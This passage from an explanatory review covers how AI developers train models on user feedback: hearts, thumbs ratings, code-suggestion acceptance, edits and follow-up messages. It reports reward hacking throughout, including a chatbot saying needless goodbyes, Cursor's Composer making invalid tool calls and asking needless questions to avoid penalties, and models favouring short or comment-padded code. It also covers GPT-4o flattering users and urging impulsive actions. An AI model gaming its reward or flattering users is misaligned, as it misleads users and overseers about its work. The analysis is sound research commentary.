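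| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. It was far too large to be due to chance, and it was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The responses were no longer than before, but they were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The training rewarded hearts and the test counted them, so the result shows that the method can produce more hearts. The helpfulness scores suggest that doing so made the responses less helpful.

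The aggressive version also engaged in *reward hacking*, raising its reward in a way its designers did not intend. It ended conversations unnecessarily, and when one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The classifier therefore scored farewells highly, even though the hearts probably reflected approval of the whole conversation, which is an example of the h(x) problem.

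Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a reasonable compromise. They suggested that future training count the P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two. This could stop needless goodbyes, but it would catch a pleasing falsehood only if the helpfulness model gave it a low score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a more serious problem when it gave thumbs ratings a larger role in training. Its update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

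Before the launch, the model did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some were concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and launched the model.

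OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained of excessive praise. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

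OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May was more specific but more cautious about causes, offering an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

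Changes that look harmless individually can combine to favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank response 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the balance 0.6 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank response ahead by 0.4 points, but both together put the flattering one ahead by 0.2.

This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that voters on Chatbot Arena penalise unwarranted disagreement more than unwarranted agreement. But OpenAI did not report training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. The sycophancy may also have started before this update. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates".

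OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models before release, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

### What emerged later

In November 2025, the New York Times published an investigation of these events, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in March, the month before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT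 Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

In its own account, OpenAI also says that it gave A/B results more weight than testers' doubts. The newspaper adds what the tests had shown and describes the doubts as more definite, reporting that the team thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Return visits could not settle that concern, because a user may return to an assistant because it helps her or flatters her.

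The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain a pattern that began in March. The cases also do not by themselves show that ChatGPT caused the crises.

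Later models appear to be less sycophantic. In OpenAI's targeted tests, reported in UNN's *Artificial intelligence is beginning to argue with humans*, the rate of sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to less than 6% for GPT-5. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, published in October 2026, cites outside research by the nonprofit Transluce, which found the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. It is unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from changes in how thumbs ratings were used.

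When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users preferred the older model and complained that GPT-5 was robotic. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a few months to appease them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* reports that OpenAI retired the model for good in February 2026, over the objections of many users.

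## Accepting, keeping and editing a suggestion

About one message in a thousand from Meta's chatbot gets a heart. Coding assistants produce far more feedback, because a programmer responds to almost every suggestion, even if only by typing past it. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The company behind Cursor records which suggestions users accept.

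Suppose a programmer is writing a function that calculates the average value of a shop's orders for the day. Her coding assistant suggests `return total / len(orders)`, which divides the total by the number of orders, and she presses Tab to accept it. The code works until the shop has a day without orders, when the program tries to divide by zero and crashes.

*Acceptance* means taking a suggestion into one's own work, as she did. *Retention* means that the accepted text is still there, unchanged or nearly so, after a stated time. If the developer checks ten minutes later, her line will count as both accepted and retained.

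### What each event leaves out

Between the grey text and the finished program there are several steps, and the developer sees only some of them.

| Step | What the developer can record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The suggestion and the code around it | Whether she wanted help at that moment |
| Noticing | Nothing directly | Whether she read the line |
| Judgment | The delay before her next action | Whether she spent it checking the line or planning her own code |
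| Acceptance | The Tab key | Whether she thought the line was right or only wanted a closer look |
| Later check | Test runs, in some tools | Whether she considered a day without orders |
| Retention or change | The text that survives | Why she kept or changed it |

Rejections are just as ambiguous. In the 2022 version of GitHub's Copilot, typing anything that differed from the suggestion counted as rejecting it, so a programmer could reject a suggestion without looking at it. She could also reject one that had helped her, if she learned a function's name from it and then wrote her own version.

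In *Reading Between the Lines* (not the later work on Cider Chat with the same main title), researchers from MIT and Microsoft studied what happens between the recorded events. They had 21 programmers use Copilot on short tasks, then watch a recording of their own session and label what they had been doing. Acceptance depended heavily on when a suggestion appeared, as the programmers accepted 34% of suggestions overall but only 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code.

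Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used the same labels in *When to Show a Suggestion?* to measure how much this matters. A model that predicted acceptance from the code, the suggestion and the programmer's recent actions was right 61.9% of the time. Adding information about what the programmer was doing, which ordinary logs do not contain, raised its accuracy to 83.6%.

Acceptance rates also vary from person to person, and among the 21 programmers they ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. The two most useful predictors of acceptance were the version of the code editor, which roughly tracked the version of the AI model, and the share of earlier suggestions the same person had accepted. Comparing two models by acceptance rate therefore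 requires assigning users to them at random. Otherwise, one model may look better because its users accept suggestions more readily.

### Accepting first and checking later

Some of the 21 programmers accepted suggestions before they had decided whether the code was right. One reason was that suggestions appear in grey text, which is hard to read, while accepted code appears in the editor's usual colours. Another was that Copilot sometimes suggested code one line at a time. When it suggested a line that called `cost`, a function that did not exist yet, the programmer could not judge the line until Copilot had suggested the function as well.

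The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Including the time they spent checking after acceptance raised the average checking time for the first group from about 3 seconds to 15. Because accepting before checking inflates the acceptance rate, the researchers recommended counting the suggestions that are still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes.

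That would remove code that the programmer deletes once she has read it properly, but not the line that averages the orders, because she has no reason to touch that line until the program crashes. Code can also survive because nobody reads it again.

### Planted mistakes

Researchers can test more directly whether people check what they accept by giving them suggestions they should refuse. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, an assistant that suggests one line of code at a time and occasionally plants a line that does not fit, which they call an attention check. For example, a student who needs to increase a counter might get a line that decreases it. The researchers analysed the work of 55 students in a first-year programming course, who did not know about the checks.

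Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key also failed more of the checks (a rank correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation arises because accepting a planted line raises both figures. But if the students had accepted only lines that fitted, they would all have refused the planted ones and there would have been no correlation, so the frequent accepters seem to have checked less carefully.

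Their programs were hardly any worse, though. The correlation between the Tab acceptance rate and the number of tests a student's program passed was −0.10. Clover counted an immediate edit as a rejection but ignored later edits, so a student who accepted a planted line, ran the program and then fixed it still failed the check. The scores also tended to be very low or perfect (22 students passed all 26 tests), which makes a relationship harder to detect. All the students worked on the same problem.

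Students sometimes typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab. Clover recorded 71 of these "slow accepts", which a count of Tab presses alone would have missed. In 53 of them, the student changed the line immediately afterwards.

### When to show a suggestion

Developers use acceptance data to decide when an assistant should stay silent, since every bad suggestion costs the programmer time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues compare the expected time with and without a suggestion. If she would need as long to write the code after a rejection as she would have needed without any suggestion, showing it saves time when:

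p > (v + τ) / (w − e)

Here p is the probability that she accepts, v the time she spends checking the suggestion, τ the time she waits for it, w the time she would need to write the code herself, and e the time she spends editing the suggestion if she accepts it. Suppose checking takes 5 seconds, writing 30 and editing 10, and she does not have to wait. The threshold is then 5/20, or 25%. She saves 15 seconds when she accepts a suggestion and loses 5 when she rejects one.

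In practice these times are hard to predict. The researchers' best estimate of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they used the predicted chance of acceptance alone. They tested this method on two weeks of records from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft. The method could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and users had rejected 94.7% of those.

Cursor trained its model to make the decision itself. Jain illustrates the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

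0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. To use a different threshold t, the developer sets the rewards to 1 − t and −t. (The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

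The rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 have the same ratio as the 15 seconds saved and 5 seconds lost in the earlier example. But the time saved depends on how much editing the accepted code needs, which this simple reward doesn't take into account. If a subtle mistake takes the programmer 40 seconds to repair, she spends 45 seconds on code she could have written in 30, and the model still receives a reward of 0.75.

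Training uses policy gradient, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The change to the model's parameters follows the average, over recorded actions, of:

R × ∇ ln π(a | s)

In this formula, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, which may be to show nothing, and R is the reward. The last part, ∇ ln π(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and a negative R reverses it. The calculation is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

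The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. On these figures, Cursor interrupted its users less without giving them noticeably more code they wanted. That is an improvement, but a different one from writing better code.

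### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less at a time. Suppose it generates a five-line function, and each line has an 80% chance of being what the programmer wants if the previous lines are. The chance that all five lines are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, compared with 80% for the first line alone. An assistant optimized only for acceptance rate should therefore stop after the first line, although the whole function would save far more typing.

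Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 Python problems whose correct solutions they knew. They cut each solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on Copilot users' decisions to predict which fragment a programmer was most likely to accept. When the program already contained a line or more of the solution, the top-ranked fragment covered no more than the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. All the fragments were correct, so mistakes in the longer ones cannot explain the bias. The model may have learned part of it from the selection of suggestions that Copilot showed users. The bias did not appear when the program contained only a description of the task.

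GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. It originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also optimises for other measures, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. The example below shows how the choice of measure can change which of two models looks better.

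| | Model with short suggestions | Model with long suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Length of each | 10 characters | 100 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 25 |
| Characters retained from each accepted suggestion | 10 | 80 |
| Total characters retained | 400 | 2,000 |

The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but the second contributes five times as much code. Counting characters has the opposite weakness, because it rewards length. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions and filled them with too many comments. Comments explain code but don't affect how it runs, so a programmer may well leave an unnecessary one in place, and its characters would then count as retained. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

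A newer Copilot model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also had 35% less delay, so some of the gain may have come from suggestions arriving before the programmer had moved on. GitHub also checks whether completed programs build and pass their tests before it releases a model. The order-averaging line would fail this check if a test included a day without orders.

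### Acceptance, speed and the feeling of speed

*Reading Between the Lines* cites a survey of more than 2,000 Copilot users in which people who accepted a larger share of suggestions tended to feel more productive. Acceptance predicted this feeling better than retention did. It is therefore a reasonable measure of whether users think an assistant is helping them, but whether people who accept more suggestions actually get more done is a separate question.

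*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later compared acceptance with measured performance. In the experiment, 243 people, mostly students, had 35 minutes to complete as many programming tasks as they could. Some had no assistant, and the others had either a chat assistant or one that suggested code as they typed. The table shows the three models tested in both forms. The acceptance rates are for suggestions made as people typed, and the times combine both forms.

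| Model | Suggestions accepted | Time per task compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter |

Participants accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful of the three models, although those who used it finished tasks about as quickly as those who used GPT-3.5. Many complained that its suggestions did not fit the code they had already written, and its chat version took about twice as long to reply as the others.

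The order of the two CodeLlama models is uncertain. The difference between their acceptance rates could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.19), as could the time saved with CodeLlama-34b compared with no assistant (p = 0.12). But among people who used the chat versions, those with the larger model were 22.8% faster, with a margin of error that excluded zero. GPT-3.5 came first on both acceptance and speed, so the two measures are somewhat related. The experiment shows that acceptance can rank models in the wrong order, but it is too small to show how often this happens.

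Retention matched the time savings better. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were more likely than those from CodeLlama-7b to remain unchanged for up to a minute.

People can also misjudge how much an assistant helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without them.

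The size of the slowdown is uncertain (the blogger Dubach gives a range of 2% to 39%), and it applies to tools from early 2025. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, later estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, though the range for each estimate includes a slowdown of up to 9%. These estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and according to Dubach, 30% to 50% withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, but it cannot tell from its data by how much.

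The newer results make it less likely that AI tools slow experienced developers down today. They do not change the first trial's finding that a group of experts thought they were saving time while they were losing it. The trial did not compare acceptance rates, but if acceptance tracks how helpful a tool feels, as the Copilot survey suggests, it can be high even when the tool slows developers down.

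### Training Composer every five hours

Cursor's Tab model predicts small changes. Its other model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, changes code and runs commands until it has finished what the user requested. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions.

In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model and runs tests to check that the new version is not noticeably worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

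The company prefers this to training only in simulated projects because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. A simulated user may accept code that a real one would discard. Most real users react within an hour of receiving an edit, so their responses can be used in the next round.

Cursor tested the method on users of Composer 1.5 and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
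|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without margins of error or starting values. If 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, about 81.8% persisted afterwards. Both measures improved, and small gains can matter when a model makes millions of edits. But users' reactions also supplied the training rewards, so the test is not independent evidence that the code improved. Shorter delays may also have made some users more patient.

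Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties during training. The first involved *tool calls*, the instructions it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so the example could not earn a negative reward. Composer therefore began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A discarded example cannot directly reinforce the behaviour in it, but if penalties make every ordinary attempt at a hard task less likely, behaviour that carries no penalty becomes more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid tool calls as negative examples.

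The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

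Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward. They argue that these exploits are also less likely to succeed than in a simulation, because users who are trying to finish their work are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is correct, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want.

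The argument's own examples give it only limited support. In the first, the broken calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded the training examples that contained them, so the annoyance could not affect training. In the second, a user who received a needless question had no bad code to reject, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited. More feedback of the kind Cursor was already using would not have corrected either problem.

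Real users can notice failures that nobody thought to include in a simulation. A fast cycle lets Cursor correct a bad reward within hours, although each faulty version reaches real users in the meantime. But users will not complain about a mistake they do not notice. If Composer wrote the order-averaging function, the programmer would probably keep it, and Cursor would record a success. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects to get feedback less often but on finished work. That feedback should catch more errors of this kind if people test the work before they react.

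### Three signals in one edit

An edit gives the developer more information than acceptance or rejection, because it shows what the user wanted instead. Suppose an assistant drafts the email "Please send the report by Friday" for a manager, who changes "Friday" to "Monday" and sends it. The developer can learn from this edit in three ways.

The developer can treat the edited version as a better example and train the model to reproduce it. If the model gave "Monday" a probability of 10% at that point in the sentence, the loss for that word is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Training that raises the probability to 50% reduces the loss to 0.69. The model also learns to imitate the five words the manager left alone, which he may have liked or may have thought were not worth changing.

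The developer can store the edit as a preference for the edited version over the original. If a reward model gives both versions the same score, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance that the edited one wins, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the edited version scores 2 points higher, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Because the two versions differ in only one word, their tone and length are almost the same, so the preference is much less ambiguous than an ordinary vote.

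**As a penalty.** The developer can measure how much the manager changed using *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" gives a distance of one word out of six, or three letters, since both words end in "day". Using the negative of the word distance as the reward, here −1, would encourage the model to write drafts that need fewer changes. Edit distance doesn't reflect which words were changed or how much they mattered. If the manager had kept Friday but replaced "Please" with "Could you", the distance would have been two words, although a wrong deadline matters more than a change of tone.

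All three depend on the user editing the draft instead of starting again. If the manager deletes a draft he dislikes and writes his own, the developer may see only a rejection, so edited drafts tend to be those that were already fairly good. An untouched draft counts as having zero edits whether he approved every word or sent it without reading it.

### Why the user changed the text

Whatever made the manager write "Monday", training on the edit as an example, a preference or a cost would discourage "Friday" in the same way. The draft may have been wrong because an earlier message had set the deadline for Monday, in which case the edit corrects the model. His plans may have changed after the assistant wrote the draft, which was right at the time. Or he may have misremembered, and the edit makes a good email worse because the client does need the report by Friday.

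The conversation can help separate these cases. If the manager's request or the messages he supplied already gave Monday as the deadline, the model missed it. If they gave Friday, the edit reflects either new information or a mistake, and the developer should probably not train on it. If they mentioned no deadline, the model invented one and should have left a blank or asked.

Edits that express taste are easier to recognise when a user makes them repeatedly. A manager who removes "Please" from every email an assistant drafts probably likes a brisk style, and the assistant could store that preference and apply it to his future emails without changing anyone else's. Training the shared model on his edits would make it curter with people who prefer politeness.

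If thousands of people make the same change, personal taste and changed plans become less likely explanations, but the change could still be a shared mistake. For example, many users who ask for advice to send to a friend with a cold might replace "antibiotics will not help" with "ask your doctor for antibiotics". The edit would make the message worse, but the original draft would look at fault by all three measures.

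Code has the advantage that a developer can often run both versions. If the programmer later changes her line to return zero when there are no orders, a test with an empty list will crash on the original and pass on the edited version. If she only renames `total` to `sum_of_orders`, every test will give the same result on both versions, which suggests the edit was stylistic.

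## Rephrasing, complaints and corrections in conversation

A user who finds the wrong day in a drafted email can type "Monday, not Friday" and have the assistant redo it instead of editing the draft by hand. Developers value such messages because users send them without being asked and often explain what went wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. But users write them to get what they want next, so a developer who treats them as grades for the last response has to guess how the user judged it.

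### What a follow-up can mean

Suppose a cook asks for a pasta recipe, reads the response and sends another message about pasta.

| What happened | Her second message | What it implies about the first response |
|---|---|---|
| She had asked for no dairy, and the recipe contains butter | "No butter, milk or cheese" | It was bad |
| She asked for "something light" and meant low in calories | "I meant fewer calories" | It was a fair reading of an unclear request |
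| She remembers that one of her guests is vegan | "Make it vegan" | It was good when the assistant wrote it |
| She is curious | "Would oat milk work in this?" | It was probably good enough to build on |

A program that looks only for a second request on the same subject would treat all four as the same event.

Silence from users is no easier to interpret. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, discuss a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019. Annotators marked 48 errors, but users gave only 11 pieces of feedback, so most errors drew no comment.

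Praise can also be a misleading signal. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused. This praise was sincere, but training on it would teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

Search companies were the first to treat quick reformulations as a sign of dissatisfaction, since someone who types a query, clicks on nothing and types a longer version has probably not found what she wanted. Ponnusamy and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. Their system pooled rephrasings from many users to learn which wording tended to succeed after another had failed, then used the successful wording when someone else made the failed request. As with edits, a pattern pooled from many users is less likely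 to come from people merely changing their minds.

### Finding feedback in logs

A chatbot's users can ask for almost anything, so developers need a way to recognise feedback in ordinary conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted this feedback into the five categories, four negative and one positive, that Liu and colleagues later adopted. One member of Don-Yehiya's team read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection, and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. Feedback appeared 101 times, in 77 of these conversations.

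| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | The user asks for the same thing in other words | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A second person also annotated the first 100 conversations. The two annotators agreed reasonably well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

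A million conversations were too many to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Mixtral, to find and classify the feedback. In the conversations that people had read, it flagged 134 passages, 58 of which were feedback. Its precision was therefore 43%, and its recall (the share of real feedback that it found) was 58%. It put only 38 of the 58 in the right category.

Some of Mixtral's mistakes are debatable. One user told a chatbot he was interested in how it worked, got a general answer, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral took this as a request for something the answer had left out, while the annotator took it as a new question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such cases still carry a relevant signal. That may be true, but if both readings are equally fair, a developer has little reason to penalise the earlier answer.

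The method extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole collection, with about 15 negative pieces for every positive one. The imbalance makes sense, since users can get a better answer by complaining but not by giving thanks. Liu and colleagues later used GPT-4o-mini and a better prompt to try the harder task of labelling every message in a conversation. Precision was 61%, but recall was only 36%.

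In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in the WildChat logs. It labelled 26.5% of them as renewed attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback, and 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of users' messages. People who got what they wanted early have already left by then, so long conversations contain a large share of those who did not, and the higher figure does not necessarily mean that assistants get worse as a conversation goes on.

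### What users thought but did not type

These methods can find only what users say in the conversation. To study what users leave unsaid, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,155 conversations from 1,058 people for *ThoughtTrace* and asked them to write private notes as they chatted. Participants chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each. They could note why they sent a message and how they felt about each response. They wrote 10,174 notes, which the assistant never saw. Chuanyang Jin led both this study and the WildChat analysis.

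In one example, a nervous first-time traveller asked for help preparing for a conference trip and got a standard checklist. She noted that it felt generic and ignored the conference, but her next message only asked for a structured breakdown. Someone who liked the checklist and wanted more detail could have sent the same message.

Most of the notes about responses (72.2%) were approving. The main complaints were about missing or irrelevant content (11.9%), presentation (6.4%) and length or breadth (6.1%). Participants usually extended the conversation whatever their reaction, so the kind of message they sent next was a poor indicator of their satisfaction.

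The researchers gave three leading models of the time, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, each conversation up to a given response, along with the user's next message if there was one. The models had to guess the user's reaction in one sentence. Another model then scored how closely the guess matched the user's real note, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (a full match). The average score was 2.54, and the best model's was 2.87. The test is strict, because a model that correctly guesses the user was pleased can still lose points for giving the wrong reason. Even so, a developer who uses a model to infer satisfaction from a log should expect many errors.

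The same 1,985 conversations yielded 1,000 usable cases of dissatisfaction from the notes and 450 from the messages. The ratio is rough because the two counts followed different rules. For the notes, the researchers counted reactions that a model had labelled as one of the three kinds of complaint. For the messages, GPT-5.4 read each response with the user's follow-up and decided whether the user was dissatisfied. Both counts left out texts of fewer than six words, so "That's wrong" in the chat would not have counted. Users could also write notes about the last response in a conversation, which has no follow-up message.

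The instructions told participants to say where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, which may have prompted complaints they would not otherwise have thought of. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that asking people for their thoughts can change those thoughts, and that paid participants differ from people who open a chatbot for their own reasons. These effects probably don't account for the whole difference, because people often put up with a mediocre answer and move on.

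### Rewriting the failed answer

Developers can learn from a complaint by using it to write the answer that the user should have received. *WildFeedback* (2024), which selected about 20,000 conversations from WildChat, and Jin and colleagues' 2025 work both take this approach. When the cook writes "No butter, milk or cheese", a language model reads her request, the recipe with butter and her complaint, and writes a recipe without dairy. The developer stores the two recipes as a comparison, with the new one marked as better.

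Jin and colleagues train on such pairs with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to changes in the language model's own probabilities:

P(rewrite over original) = σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − ln(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

Here y⁺ is the rewrite and y⁻ is the original, while π and π_ref are again the model in training and its fixed copy. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the recipe without dairy four times as likely and the one with butter half as likely. The difference in brackets is ln 4 − ln 0.5, or 2.08, and the formula gives the rewrite a 55% chance of winning. Training raises this figure by making the rewrite more likely relative to the original. The complaint is not part of x, so the model learns to leave out the butter even when nobody has complained.

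This is right if the cook had asked for no dairy, but wrong if she had asked for any pasta recipe and only later wanted a vegan one. To reduce the harm from such mistakes, Jin and colleagues also give the model a summary of the user's preferences from their other conversations, so that it can connect the rewrite to that person. They discard a rewrite if a reward model given the same summary scores it below the original, and they also filter for general quality. They report that quality filtering was essential.

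The resulting models did better than several alternatives at personalisation and at following instructions, and a study with human judges gave the same result. The researchers were training Meta's Llama and did not want to use ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new responses to go between them. The users had been complaining about ChatGPT's answers, and some of their complaints may not fit Llama's, which makes the result hard to interpret.

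*ThoughtTrace* tested the same method with private notes in place of messages. GPT-5.4 wrote the rewrites, and the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on the pairs. Its style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 22.5% to 43.6% with rewrites based on messages and to 48.1% with rewrites based on notes. The notes supplied more than twice as many pairs, which may explain some of their advantage. Since a much stronger model wrote all the rewrites, the small model would probably have improved by imitating them even if the feedback had been useless.

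### Scoring each word in hindsight

A rewrite changes the whole response, although the user may have objected to only part of it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, work out which parts were at fault without writing a new response. They show the model the user's follow-up and ask how likely it would have been to write each token of its original response had it known what was coming. The score for a token is:

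log π(y_i | x, o, y_before) − log π(y_i | x, y_before)

In this formula, x is the conversation up to the response, y_i is the token, y_before is the part of the response before it, and o is the follow-up. A positive score means the token looks better in hindsight, and a negative score means it looks worse.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

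| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 70% | 75% | +0.07 |
| , (the comma) | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |

Training uses policy gradient, the method Cursor uses for its Tab model, with this score as the reward for each token. "YES" becomes slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so next time the model will tend to stop after one word. A thumbs-down would have given the whole response a single negative reward, including the "YES", which the user did not object to.

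The method also handles unrelated follow-ups well. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero, because knowing about the question would not have changed how the model wrote the email. This removes much of the need to sort messages into categories first.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. They also trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations taken at random from WildChat. Its scores were:

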